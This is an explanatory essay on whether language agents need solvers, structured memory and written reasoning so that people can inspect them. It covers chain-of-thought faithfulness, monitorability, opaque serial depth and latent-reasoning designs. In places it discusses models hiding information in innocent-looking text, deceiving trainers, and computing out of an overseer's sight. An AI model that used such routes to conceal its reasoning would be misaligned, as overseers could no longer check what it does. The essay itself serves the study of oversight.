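# Whether capable AI agents need explicit reasoning tools and structured memory for inspectable reasoning

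## What are the tools, the memory and the inspection in question?

A language agent is a computer system in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions one after another. It might search the web, edit files, run code or answer a shop's customers. To choose well, the agent has to reason. Some of that reasoning happens inside the model, as arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and the model writes some of it down as ordinary text. The agent can also hand some of it to outside aids, such as programs that do logic, software that checks proofs, or databases that keep facts in order. Researchers disagree about whether capable agents will depend on such aids, and whether the aids make it easier for people to inspect what an agent is doing.

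### How a language agent works

Hannah Moran of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" at a workshop that Willison (2025) attended.

The model is a neural network with a very large set of fixed numbers, called weights, which training has tuned to continue text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network's layers turn the tokens into intermediate numbers, called activations, and the last layer gives a probability to every token that could come next. The software then picks one. Each run through the layers, called a forward pass, produces one token. To write a sentence, the model repeats the pass many times, adding the newest token to its input each time.

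A chain of thought is the working a model writes out before it answers. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), reports that in 2022, giving one model worked examples with intermediate steps raised its score on grade-school word problems from 16% to 47%. Users no longer need to supply the examples, because developers now train models on problems whose answers a program can check, and this training produces long chains of thought. A model can also do some multi-step work in its activations without writing it out, which is called latent reasoning.

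The model keeps nothing between calls. Van Duijn and colleagues write it as a function, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p and returns an answer a. The model can take account of an earlier answer only if that answer is in the new prompt. A model's context window is the most text it can handle in one call, counting both input and output. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, Claude Opus 5.5 takes a million tokens, and 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages, so a million is roughly 2,500 pages. Even a large window has limits, because models recall details less accurately as it fills. Isabella He (2026) uses the common name for this, "context rot", in *Context engineering*, a guide for developers from Anthropic.

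The rest of the agent is ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold (many engineers say "harness"). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold sends the model the user's request, a list of tools and the format for calling each. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is structured text such as a request to run the command that lists the files in a folder. The model cannot run anything itself, so the scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This loop can repeat hundreds of times for a single user request.

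Every tool call passes through the scaffold, which can keep an exact log for an inspector to read. The model's reasoning is less exposed. In Bolin's example, the user's machine receives a short summary of it and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. When a conversation is about to exceed the context window, Codex compacts it, replacing it with a shorter version. Part of that version is also encrypted, so a user cannot read everything the agent carries forward.

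### Solvers, proof assistants and memory

A solver is a program that decides whether a set of formal statements can all be true together, or whether another statement follows from them. Given "x or y" and "not x", a solver finds that both can be true, with x false and y true. If "not y" is added, it finds that the three cannot all be true. The simplest solvers handle only true-or-false variables like these; others, such as Microsoft's Z3, also handle numbers and lists. Some problems take too long to solve. The answers a solver does return are dependable, but they apply only to the formulas it was given. In an agent, the language model usually translates ordinary language into those formulas, a separate step called formalisation.

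A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof that a person or model has written in a formal language. Lean comes up most often in recent AI work. Each line of a formal proof must be an axiom, an assumption, or something that follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so checking the proof takes no judgement, though finding it can take a great deal of ingenuity.

Structured memory is information that an agent keeps outside the model in a form with defined fields, links or rules. One example is a shop's table of orders, with one column for the date of purchase and another for the item. Another is a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named things. Plain-text memory, the alternative, consists of notes in ordinary language that the agent writes to a file and rereads later. Anthropic's memory tool is plain-text memory under these definitions, although Isabella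 He describes it as "structured note-taking", because it lets the model view, create, edit and delete files in a folder, and the text in those files can take any form.

One can also sort an agent's memory by what it contains. The usual scheme for this is CoALA, which Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*. They took its four kinds of memory from Soar, an older AI design that ran on explicit rules and drew in turn on psychology. In a shop's customer-service agent the four would look like this:

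- Working memory holds what the current decision needs: the customer's message, the agent's goal, any results so far.
- Episodic memory holds past experience, such as how last week's dispute over a toaster went.
- Semantic memory holds facts, the refund policy among them.
- Procedural memory holds the know-how. Part of it is implicit in the model's weights and part is explicit in the scaffold's code.

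*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) equates working memory with the context window. CoALA defines it a little more broadly, as a store that lasts across calls and that the scaffold uses to build each prompt. Sumers and colleagues also warn that letting an agent rewrite its own procedures is much riskier than letting it record facts or experiences, because the changes can introduce bugs or undermine the designers' intentions.

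*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) objects that CoALA groups facts and experiences under long-term memory without distinguishing how an agent should update them. If the shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, the new rule should replace the old one, while the memory of one customer's complaint should fade unless it becomes part of a pattern. This seems right, and an agent that treats the two alike could easily end up applying last year's policy. But CoALA doesn't require any of its four kinds of memory to be structured. Semantic memory can be a database or a collection of encyclopedia articles. So an agent may need memory for any job that outlasts its context window without needing that memory to be structured.

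### What an inspector may want

An agent's reasoning is legible if a person inspecting it can follow it without special decoding. Prose is usually legible, unlike activations, although researchers can extract some information from them. Aghzal and colleagues studied a web agent, built on a small model, that tried to use buttons and search boxes that were not on the page in about a third of its actions. A simple classifier reading the activations predicted these errors before the model had written any tokens, with a score of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers could only partly explain why the errors happened.

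One may also want assurance that the reasoning drove the action. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a path from the prompt, through the chain of thought, to the answer. If the model bypasses the chain of thought, the text may read well without having affected the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, ask that a faithful explanation identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they combine, though it need not list every internal operation.

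An inspector may instead care only whether the result is right. Verification means checking a result or an action against a stated requirement, regardless of the process that produced it.

Reasoning can be legible, faithful or verifiable without being all three, as a simple sum shows. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. The network partly used a kind of table lookup, "something near 36 plus something near 60", alongside features that did calculation. When the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the digits and carrying the one. That description is legible but unfaithful, though the answer is right, as anyone can verify by subtracting 59 from 95. If a model really did add digit by digit but failed to carry and wrote 85,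 its working would be legible and faithful but the result would be wrong. If it reached 95 through a private shorthand that no reader could follow, the reasoning would be faithful but illegible, and the answer could still be verified.

Haiku's description came after the answer, but working written beforehand can also be unreliable. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model is finding the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12. It writes that the long side is 16, then uses the correct 13 further down without comment and gets the perimeter right. A reader who followed the written steps would have reached a different perimeter.

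A correct answer is also weak evidence that the reasoning given with it is faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness across the models and datasets it covered. Legibility and faithfulness are more closely related, though still far from the same thing. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found that training a model to be more faithful tended to make its reasoning easier to follow as well. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Du, Hoyle and colleagues restarted a model 50 times from each point in its chain of thought and counted how often it reached the same final answer. One geometry solution contained two similar sentences, both along the lines of "maybe I made an error". A reader could not have told from the wording that one made no difference to the outcome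 while the other raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%.

Researchers have devised various tests of faithfulness, but overseers often settle for a more modest property called monitorability, which is how well they can predict or detect an agent's behaviour from its written reasoning. A chain of thought might omit much of the agent's reasoning and still reveal that the agent is about to do something it shouldn't.

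### One refund, seen three ways

Suppose a shop has an agent that handles refunds under one rule: "Refunds are given within 30 days if the item is unopened or defective". A customer bought a kettle 12 days ago, opened the box, and writes that the kettle does not heat. The agent pays the refund. How the agent worked determines what an inspector finds afterwards.

If it reasoned in free text, there will be a passage like this:

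> The purchase was 12 days ago, which is inside the 30-day limit. The box has been opened, but the kettle does not heat, so it counts as defective. I will issue the refund.

If it called a solver, the log holds the formulas that went out and the verdict that came back. (The English rule has more than one reading, and the first line commits to one of them.)

```
rule:    refund if (days <= 30) and (unopened or defective)
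facts:   days = 12, unopened = false, defective = true
query:   does "refund" follow?
result:  yes
```

If it worked from a stored record, the inspector can look up the entry:

```
order:     4471, kettle, bought 2 May
opened:    yes
fault:     does not heat (source: customer message, 14 May)
policy:    refunds, version 3
decision:  refund paid, 14 May
```

The free text is the easiest of the three to read but the hardest to tie to the payment, because the model might have decided on the refund before writing any of it. Anyone can rerun the solver call and get the same verdict, but that verdict explains the payment only if the agent acted on it. The shop could guarantee this by having the scaffold release money only after a "yes". The record shows where each fact came from and which version of the policy was in force, but not how the agent got from the facts to the decision. In all three,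 "defective" rests on the customer's word, and verifying it would require testing the kettle.

Asking whether agents "need" these aids therefore combines three questions. An agent needs a solver for capability if it cannot do the task without one, and nobody would claim that about the kettle example. It needs one for reliability if it can do the task but makes too many mistakes, such as getting 980 refunds in 1,000 right when the shop requires 999. People may also need the solver for inspection, even if the agent would do just as well alone, because without it they could not tell how the agent applied the rule. Better models may remove the first two needs without removing the third. Comparing an agent's benchmark scores with and without a solver provides evidence about capability and reliability, but it does not measure how much an inspector could learn from the log.

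## Why have people expected capable agents to need them, and why have others doubted it?

The idea that intelligent machines need explicit logic and organised stores of facts is much older than language agents. Researchers call this tradition symbolic AI, because its programs manipulate symbols such as "daughter" or "and" by fixed rules. Neural networks overtook it in the early 2010s. Among people who still want agents to use some of these older methods, some think agents will not be capable enough without them, and others think nobody will have good grounds to trust agents without them.

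### Cyc and the demand for reasons

Perhaps the most extreme attempt at symbolic AI is Cyc, a store of common-sense knowledge in formal logic that the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984. Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of relying on neural networks alone, used Cyc to argue that trustworthy AI needs explicit knowledge in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023).

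They start from the complaint that developers train language models to be plausible, which is different from being correct. A doctor who asked ChatGPT for the source of an answer got a convincing reference to a journal article that did not exist. Lenat and Marcus then list 16 abilities that a general AI should have before anyone trusts it where mistakes are costly. Four of them come close to a specification for inspectable reasoning:

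- Explanation: a user can keep asking "why?" and get more basic reasons each time, down to first principles or given facts, with a source for each.
- Deduction: the system draws the conclusions people would draw, and notices when one statement contradicts another.
- Defeasibility: most beliefs are true only by default, so the system withdraws a conclusion when new information undermines it, and may need to tell the people who relied on it.
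- Meta-knowledge: the system knows where its facts came from and does not present a wild guess as confidently as a well-supported answer.

Lenat and Marcus's next premise is that formal statements and an inference engine, a program that derives what follows from them, can supply all this. To work out whether someone who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling, the engine uses rules such as "a daughter is a child", "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile". It assumes that the person is not smiling and combines the rules, two at a time, until it reaches a contradiction. It then concludes that the person is smiling, and the chain of steps explains why. Lenat and Marcus call the result an argument rather than a proof because the rules have exceptions. A long chain of rules that are each usually true can lead to a false conclusion, even if every step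 is recorded correctly.

Speed is also a problem. Simple formal languages, including those of most knowledge graphs, allow fast reasoning but cannot express much of what people say. Even the difference between "every Swede has a king" and "every Swede has a mother", where the king is the same person each time and the mother is not, is hard to express in them. A logic rich enough for everything people say is far too slow to reason in directly. Lenat's team kept the rich language and wrote more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, each fast at one kind of problem, such as balancing a chemical equation, with a general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat wrote in a footnote that the team had switched the prover off about ten years earlier, after more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. Switching it off sometimes made Cyc slightly faster.

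By 2023 Cyc had taken four decades and about 2,000 person-years, and people had written tens of millions of its rules and statements by hand. It produces a complete trace of each argument, including the origin of every fact. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, statistics had linked many genetic mutations to diseases, but most of the links were noise. Cyc searched for a chain of causes behind each link, for instance from a mutation through a protein to weakened bone. Such a chain usually implied something else, like slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could look for in the patients' records. This kind of explanation is useful to an inspector because people can check it and find out if it is wrong.

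Lenat and Marcus concede that Cyc often knows too little and handles ordinary language worse than a chatbot does. They therefore want a hybrid in which a language model translates text into Cyc's language, and Cyc checks claims and supplies reasons. When the Cyc team tried this with GPT-3, on a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the model's formula represented the date as the thing that touched the object. GPT-3 is too old for this mistake to be good evidence about current models, but it shows that a hybrid can fail when the engine reasons correctly from a wrong formula. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, criticizes the whole project more harshly in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), where she says turning common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea".

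### A written language for machines

Drexler (2021), in *Language for Intelligent Machines*, proposed keeping the organised store of knowledge but letting machines write it. People accumulate knowledge by writing down things that others can build on. Drexler argued that the language models of 2021 had read a great deal but wrote nothing reliable enough to keep. Competent machines would have to both read and write, and English is a poor medium for them.

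The alternative uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meanings, with similar lists for similar meanings. An embedding can represent any word, as well as things that words describe badly, such as a particular face. A graph, which is a set of points joined by links, can represent the grammar of any sentence and many other structures. A language that uses embeddings in place of words and graphs in place of grammar can express everything English can and more. Machines would learn this language in training, translate existing text into it, and then correct and extend what they had stored.

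Drexler expected such systems to be more capable than today's models and easier to interpret. The argument about expressiveness seems sound, but it doesn't show that the systems would be interpretable. If the store can hold things that English cannot express, people won't be able to read them in English. In a bad case, a person might learn only that an entry concerns stars and not molecules. Another worry is that if a system had to keep its knowledge in tidy graphs, the neural networks that read the graphs would hold whatever didn't fit. A shared store would still have one real advantage, because people could correct an entry once for every agent that uses it. It is hard to say whether anyone has tried the idea, since Drexler grants that no sharp line separates it from the embeddings and graphs already in use.

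### Agents that think in English

In 2023, programmers began wrapping GPT-4 in scripts such as AutoGPT, which let the model set its own subgoals, search the web and save notes. The scripts often got stuck in loops. Some alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, still saw the scripts as good news.

Part of the case for these tools was that they would make agents more capable. A language model on its own was like a person with excellent verbal reflexes who could not stop and think. It lacked episodic memory and executive function, the capacity to direct one's own thinking by picking a subgoal, noticing that an approach has failed, and trying another. A scaffold could supply both by calling the model again with the right question or a relevant note from memory, and each would make the other more useful. For example, an agent that failed to order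 a hairbrush could ask itself which step had been difficult, then search its memory for earlier orders from similar websites. Progress would be fast because anyone could improve the scaffold cheaply. As a by-product, the agent's goals and plans would be in English.

The memory in these designs was a set of text files that the scaffold searched by similarity, so the argument was no reason to expect structured memory. Its proponents also accepted that the transcripts would soon be too long for people to read and that models might learn to hide meaning in them.

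A set of conjectures from the same year, the Translucent Thoughts hypotheses, gave a reason to expect hard thinking to stay in text. They run roughly as follows:

1. The first systems able to automate all cognitive work will do their reasoning and planning with language models.
2. Those models will be transformers, the standard design today, which can do only a limited number of steps in sequence within one forward pass.
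3. An effective plan to defeat humanity takes more steps than that.
4. The models will therefore have to write down intermediate results, and will do so at least partly in English.

The researcher who proposed the four conjectures put the chance that all are true at about 20%, assuming that such systems arrive before 2030, and suggested that people prepare for such a world rather than count on it. These systems would still not be safe by default, because a model can hide information in innocent-looking text. The argument concerns only written reasoning, so an agent could satisfy all four conjectures without ever calling a solver.

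In the discussion that followed, a commenter with years of experience debugging complex systems argued that reliability would require a stricter design. The commenter said that companies won't be able to sell an AI that validates bridge designs unless it almost never fails, and that engineers can't debug a system that carries its own changing thoughts from job to job. The commenter thought it at least 90% likely that AIs competing with human professionals would do small, bounded tasks from readable files and remember nothing between them. The proposer of the hypotheses gave 5% to something similar for the first fully general systems. The two were forecasting slightly different things, but such a large gap suggests that nobody had much evidence.

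Reasoning written in English can still be false, so *An LLM-based “exemplary actor”* (Leventov, 2023) proposes checking it against an outside standard. The design gives a very powerful model a compute engine such as Wolfram, a knowledge base such as Wikidata, and a set of approved textbooks on subjects from physics to ethics. The model drafts a plan and explains it. The scaffold then loads one textbook, asks the model to criticise the plan based on what that book teaches, discards trivial criticisms and has the model revise. It does this for every textbook and repeats the whole round until one produces no changes.

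In Leventov's proposal, the aids are mainly meant to build trust. Leventov expects the agent to be slower than a bare model. It may also be weaker in areas like persuasion and politics, where hunches that no textbook supports could still work, though the textbooks should improve its predictions in most other areas. Leventov acknowledges that satisfactory scientific theories of ethics and consciousness do not exist yet and, more seriously, that a model may think in terms of far more interconnected causes than any textbook describes. Its textbook-style explanations would then necessarily be unfaithful, and repeated criticism could refine them without addressing some of the real grounds for the plan. More ambitious proposals, including Guaranteed Safe AI and Scientist AI, would check actions against an explicit model of the world.

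### Will training absorb the scaffold?

Another argument for language agents is that combining weaker models should be safer than training one bigger model to the same level of ability. The weaker models do tasks people understand and pass each other results people can read, so a person can judge each step and has more places to intervene. A weaker model is also less likely to be capable of deceiving its trainers. These benefits would be of little practical use if the combined agents could not compete, so proponents also made forecasts about capability. In 2023 they expected the gaps between a model's immediate answers, its written reasoning and its use of tools to keep growing. They also expected end-to-end reinforcement learning, in which developers train an agent by trial and error on whole tasks, to add little.

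Sceptics replied that splitting a task among sub-agents rarely beat a well-written prompt, and that AutoGPT did not really work. They thought the quickest way to better agents was the end-to-end training that the optimists discounted. An agent trained this way would learn to plan in whatever way earned the most reward, and its chain of thought would become less faithful and its code less readable. One sceptic asked for examples, and somebody offered Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft fairly well by writing code. Its builders had shown that the separate parts of its scaffold mattered. The sceptic accepted this example but guessed that a large lab would train the skill into the model instead.

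Three years later, each side has been partly right. Developers did turn to reinforcement learning, and it mattered much more than the optimists had forecast. In *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) favour hand-designed scaffolds but acknowledge that models trained to reason can often break a task into parts unaided. Many explicit schemes for breaking tasks down predate such models. Training has therefore replaced much of the explicit decomposition, but not the writing or the tools, both of which coding agents such as Codex still use heavily.

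Liu and colleagues think hand-designed scaffolds are still worth having. They describe a scaffold as a graph in which each node is a language model or a tool, and the arrows show where each node's output goes. In a design called Tree of Thoughts, one model proposes next steps, another scores the partial solutions, and an ordinary search algorithm decides which to extend. An inspector can see which options the agent dropped and how it scored them. This makes the agent more legible, although each node may still be a language model whose own reasoning is as opaque as before. Some researchers would rather let models design their own scaffolds. Liu and colleagues answer that this could sacrifice interpretability, and that the models might well end up with the familiar designs anyway.

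### The bitter lesson

The best-known case against building human ideas into AI is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who later won the Turing Award. The essay describes a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first and is satisfying to them. Later the system stops improving, and eventually a rival approach overtakes it by using much more computation.

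The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go programs succeeded 20 years later with search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat methods based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the shape of the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from data replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes. Sutton argues that this happened because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so methods that can use more of it keep improving, while researchers have to add human knowledge by hand.

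Cyc fits this pattern closely. Solvers fit it less well, because a solver is largely a search program, and search is one of the two methods, along with learning, that Sutton says scale without apparent limit. The lesson therefore counts against hand-written knowledge and hand-designed ways of splitting up a task, but much less against a general-purpose tool that a model learns to use. The same distinction applies to a common rejoinder, that Stockfish, the best chess program today, combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of legal moves. That tree is used for search, which Sutton had already credited with the victory in chess.

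Sutton can also accept most evidence that symbolic parts help. Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher who trained at MIT, told Scientific American that a pure neural network needs 700,000 examples to answer questions such as "is the rubber object behind the green object?" with 99% accuracy. Her system, which recognises the objects with a neural network and reasons about them with a symbolic algorithm, needs a tenth as many examples to do the same, and still reaches 92% with a hundredth as many. That helps a lot where data are scarce, but the bitter lesson predicts an early advantage like this. However, Sutton never says how long the advantage should last, so a defender can always answer that a successful hybrid has not been overtaken yet.

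He has not softened his view, and in the same article he called adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element "probably a mistake". But his argument is about capability and leaves open whether people can check what a system does. He also thinks the contents of minds are irredeemably complex. If he is right, a capable agent's reasoning will be very hard to read directly, and people will have more reason to want outside checks on its results.

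### Marcus's claim of victory

Marcus thinks events have settled the argument in favour of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods. Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, names three things that neural networks need to borrow:

- variables and operations on them, as in y = 3x + 2;
- structured representations, in which "horse rides astronaut" reliably differs from "astronaut rides horse";
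- database-like records that distinguish individuals from kinds.

His evidence is that tools raise scores. Researchers at Apple had found that models without access to code broke down on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, once there were eight rings. Another group got much better results by letting models write code. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its own chart showed a large improvement on a difficult exam when the model had tools. These results are good evidence that tools helped the models of 2025, but weaker evidence that agents need them, because a later model might do as well without tools.

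In April 2026 Marcus went further in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, which discusses the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At its centre he found 3,167 lines of conventional code with 486 branch points, much of it one very large set of if-then rules. He concluded that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. The leaked code can't establish this, because it shows what the scaffold contains but not how much the scaffold contributes. Measuring that would require running a weaker model in the same scaffold and the original model in a much simpler one.

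Marcus's argument also depends on his definition of "neurosymbolic." He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that a language model with a code interpreter is obviously neurosymbolic. By that standard, nearly every coding agent qualifies and Marcus is right. But if-then rules that manage a program's output differ greatly from a solver that works out whether a refund follows from a shop's policy, and even more from Cyc. So one can agree with Marcus about Claude Code and still doubt that agents need formal logic or a knowledge graph.

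Marcus claims much less about trust. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he praises a hybrid system that used nearly a hundred times less energy than its rival, but he notes that it was built for a single purpose and calls the approach "not a panacea". He still thinks trustworthy AI requires explicit knowledge, better reasoning and models of the world, much as he did with Lenat. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) likewise recommend hybrids particularly where people need explainability and trustworthiness. Many of their colleagues seem to agree that neural networks are not enough. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its members in 2025, the vast majority said neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence, and most thought that getting there would require a lot of symbolic AI, according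 to Scientific American.

Benchmark scores could refute some of these positions. Others would take evidence about what inspectors can learn, or about how agents behave.

| Position | What the aids are for | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lenat and Marcus | Trust, where errors are costly | A language model that reliably gives the true grounds and sources of its answers without explicit rules |
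| Drexler | Capability and trust | Agents that do as well with notes in plain English, or stores that people cannot interpret |
| Added memory and executive function (2023) | Capability, with readable plans as a by-product | Bare models that manage long tasks equally well |
| Translucent Thoughts (2023) | Capability, through written reasoning only | A model that makes long, difficult plans without writing, or in text nobody can read |
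| Leventov | Mainly trust, at a cost in speed | Plans that pass every textbook but rest on reasons missing from the explanation |
| Readable parts and interfaces (2023) | Trust, at a given level of capability | Combined agents that deceive or misbehave as often as equally capable single models |
| End-to-end training (2023) | Little, once training has absorbed the planning | Trained agents that still gain a lot from hand-designed decomposition |
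| Sutton | Short-term capability only | A hand-built part that keeps its advantage as computation grows |
| Marcus | Capability now, and trust only with further advances | Models that do as well without code or other symbolic tools |
| Liu and colleagues | Capability and legibility | Agents that do as well with no template, or inspectors who learn nothing extra from one |

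## How much can a model compute without writing anything down?

The Translucent Thoughts conjectures assumed that a model can take only a limited number of steps before it has to write something. Researchers have since quantified that limit, and it holds for most published models. But some newer designs weaken it, and the best models of 2026 solve much harder problems without writing anything down than the best models of 2025 did.

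### Steps that have to wait for each other

Some work can be split among many people, but some has to be done in order. A thousand clerks can check a thousand receipts at once, but a thousand people are no faster than one at following a treasure hunt, because nobody can look for the next clue before finding this one. A language model does many calculations at once within a layer, but each layer needs the output of the one below. A model with 100 layers therefore takes about 100 sequential steps in one forward pass.

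Writing lets a model take more steps in sequence, because each new token goes back in at the bottom layer and the next pass can build on it. If each pass allows 100 steps in sequence, a model that writes 10,000 tokens can take up to a million.

The model also keeps many of its activations in a cache, where later tokens can look them up, but it can't continue its reasoning there. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that a layer can read only what lower layers computed at earlier positions. A result from layer 60 is available to layer 61 and above, but it can return to layer 1 for further work only if the model turns it into a token. A token also carries little information. Picking one from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 conveys less than 16 bits, while the activations behind that choice are a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers.

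*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) made the argument precise by breaking a model's arithmetic into operations on at most two numbers, then looking for the longest chain of operations that does not pass through anything a person can read. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, because a machine can add two pairs at once and then add the totals. Adding a thousand takes ten. By this count, the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models has a depth of at most 4,490 and the largest at most 11,662. These figures are far larger than the models' layer counts because each layer contains many small operations, so they are comparable only with depths counted the same way.

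Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token inside the model, and S is the number of tokens in the context. With 100 layers, d = 8,192 and a context of about a million tokens, the depth is 100 × (52 + 20 + 17), or 8,900. Doubling the context adds only 100 to the depth. As of November 2026, no open model that reasons in ordinary text had a depth above 17,000, and depth had grown slowly for years. Developers lengthened models' reasoning mostly by having them write more.

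Any estimate of how much a model can compute without writing anything down depends on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a Google model that drafts a stretch of text and refines it over many rounds. The paper puts the model's opaque depth at 1.1 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model if people can read the intermediate drafts, and at 28.6 times if they can't.

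Sheffield and colleagues count text as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human material and the developers have not since repurposed the tokens. They count a chain of thought as readable even if it has turned to gibberish during later training, because they want a figure that a developer can work out before training starts. A model with a low depth therefore has to write in order to reason at length, but people may not be able to understand what it writes.

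The same measure applies to an agent's memory. An agent that keeps notes in text, or compacts its context into a text summary, has no more opaque depth than a single forward pass. An agent that stored activations and read them back later could chain hidden computation across an entire task, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat its opaque depth as unbounded. This is a good reason to keep an agent's memory in text, but the argument doesn't depend on whether that text is structured.

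### What the theorems prove

In 2023 the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can, in one pass, solve only problems in a class known as TC0. A circuit can solve these problems in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input, if some of its components can take a majority vote over many inputs and the number of components grows at most polynomially with the input's length. The proof assumes that the precision of the model's numbers grows only very slowly with the length of the input. TC0 includes multiplying two numbers but, if a widely believed conjecture is true, not deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets.

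Merrill and Sabharwal then showed that a transformer can solve exactly the problems in P if it can write a chain of thought whose length grows as some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than such a power, and it covers most everyday computing. The theorem assumes a slightly idealised transformer and proves only that suitable weights exist, so training might never find them.

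Also in 2023, Dale Schuurmans gave a language model an outside memory that stores and retrieves text by label. He showed that an existing Google model, with no further training, could then simulate a universal Turing machine, which can carry out any computation that any computer can. This requires unlimited memory and a model that always responds correctly to a small set of prompts. The result is modest because the model only looks up the next move of a very simple machine, which is not a practical way to build a useful agent.

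These results concern inputs that grow without limit, so they may not apply to a real model, which has a maximum input length. Merrill and Sabharwal's *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) studies transformers that repeat a block of middle layers, with the number of repeats growing as the logarithm of the input's length. Such a model can determine whether two points in a network are connected and can track a changing state through a long series of updates. A fixed-depth model cannot do either for inputs of every length. The logarithm grows so slowly that in base 2 it is only about 20 for an input length of a million, and doubling the length adds one. A real model could therefore be deep enough to solve both problems for any input that fits in its context window.

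The theorems are also about the worst case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention planning when actions have partly random results, which low-depth circuits cannot do in general if standard conjectures hold. An agent planning a delivery round may never meet one of the hard cases, or it may remember a good plan from training. Finding out what a model can do on practical tasks without writing therefore requires measurement. Changing the model's design can also change the limit.

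### Reasoning without the words

Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta built one of the best-known alternatives, Coconut, in late 2024. Coconut feeds the last layer's output, called the hidden state, back into the model without turning it into a token. Hao's team first trained a model to write out its steps, then replaced these with hidden steps one at a time, starting with the first. After a set number of hidden steps, the model goes back to writing text.

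The Coconut experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which was very small even at the time. According to Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language*, Coconut and an ordinary chain of thought both scored 98.8% on one logic test, but Coconut used about a tenth as many tokens. On a test with many options to search through, Coconut scored 97% and the chain of thought scored 77.5%. Coconut did worse on elementary maths, scoring 34% against 43%.

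Hao argues that a hidden state can keep several possibilities open at once, while a written sentence has to commit to one. That may be true, but the results are weak evidence for it. On the test where Coconut did much better, a variant with identical "pause" tokens in place of hidden states did nearly as well, so most of the gain there may have come from the gradual training rather than the richer states.

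A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth model, also avoids text, by running the same layers several times before producing each token. Jonas Geiping, Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained one in 2025 with 3.5 billion parameters and eight layers. The input passes through two layers, then through a block of four a variable number of times, then through the last two. With 25 rounds through the block, this amounts to 2 + (4 × 25) + 2 = 104 layers. The model can stop when another round barely changes the result. It got about 28% of elementary maths problems right, while OLMo-7B, an older open model with twice as many parameters, got about 4%. The number of rounds also varied by subject, though nobody had trained the model to do this. For example, it used about 3.5 more rounds on moral scenarios than on high-school maths.

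Coconut's design is more worrying for an inspector than a looped model's because its hidden chain gets longer with every hidden step, while a looped model normally has to produce a token after a limited number of rounds. But some looped designs save memory by letting the early rounds for one token read cached results from the late rounds for previous tokens. Information can then travel from late rounds back to early ones without going through the text, so the hidden chain can grow with the length of the whole answer.

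Hao told Quanta that companies were unlikely to adopt such methods soon, because they would have to re-engineer their models. That obstacle looked smaller by the summer of 2026. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, trained models with a billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens of text. At each step, their design produces an ordinary token, combines it with the hidden state from the top layer, and feeds both back in. This adds less than 1% to the computation for each token.

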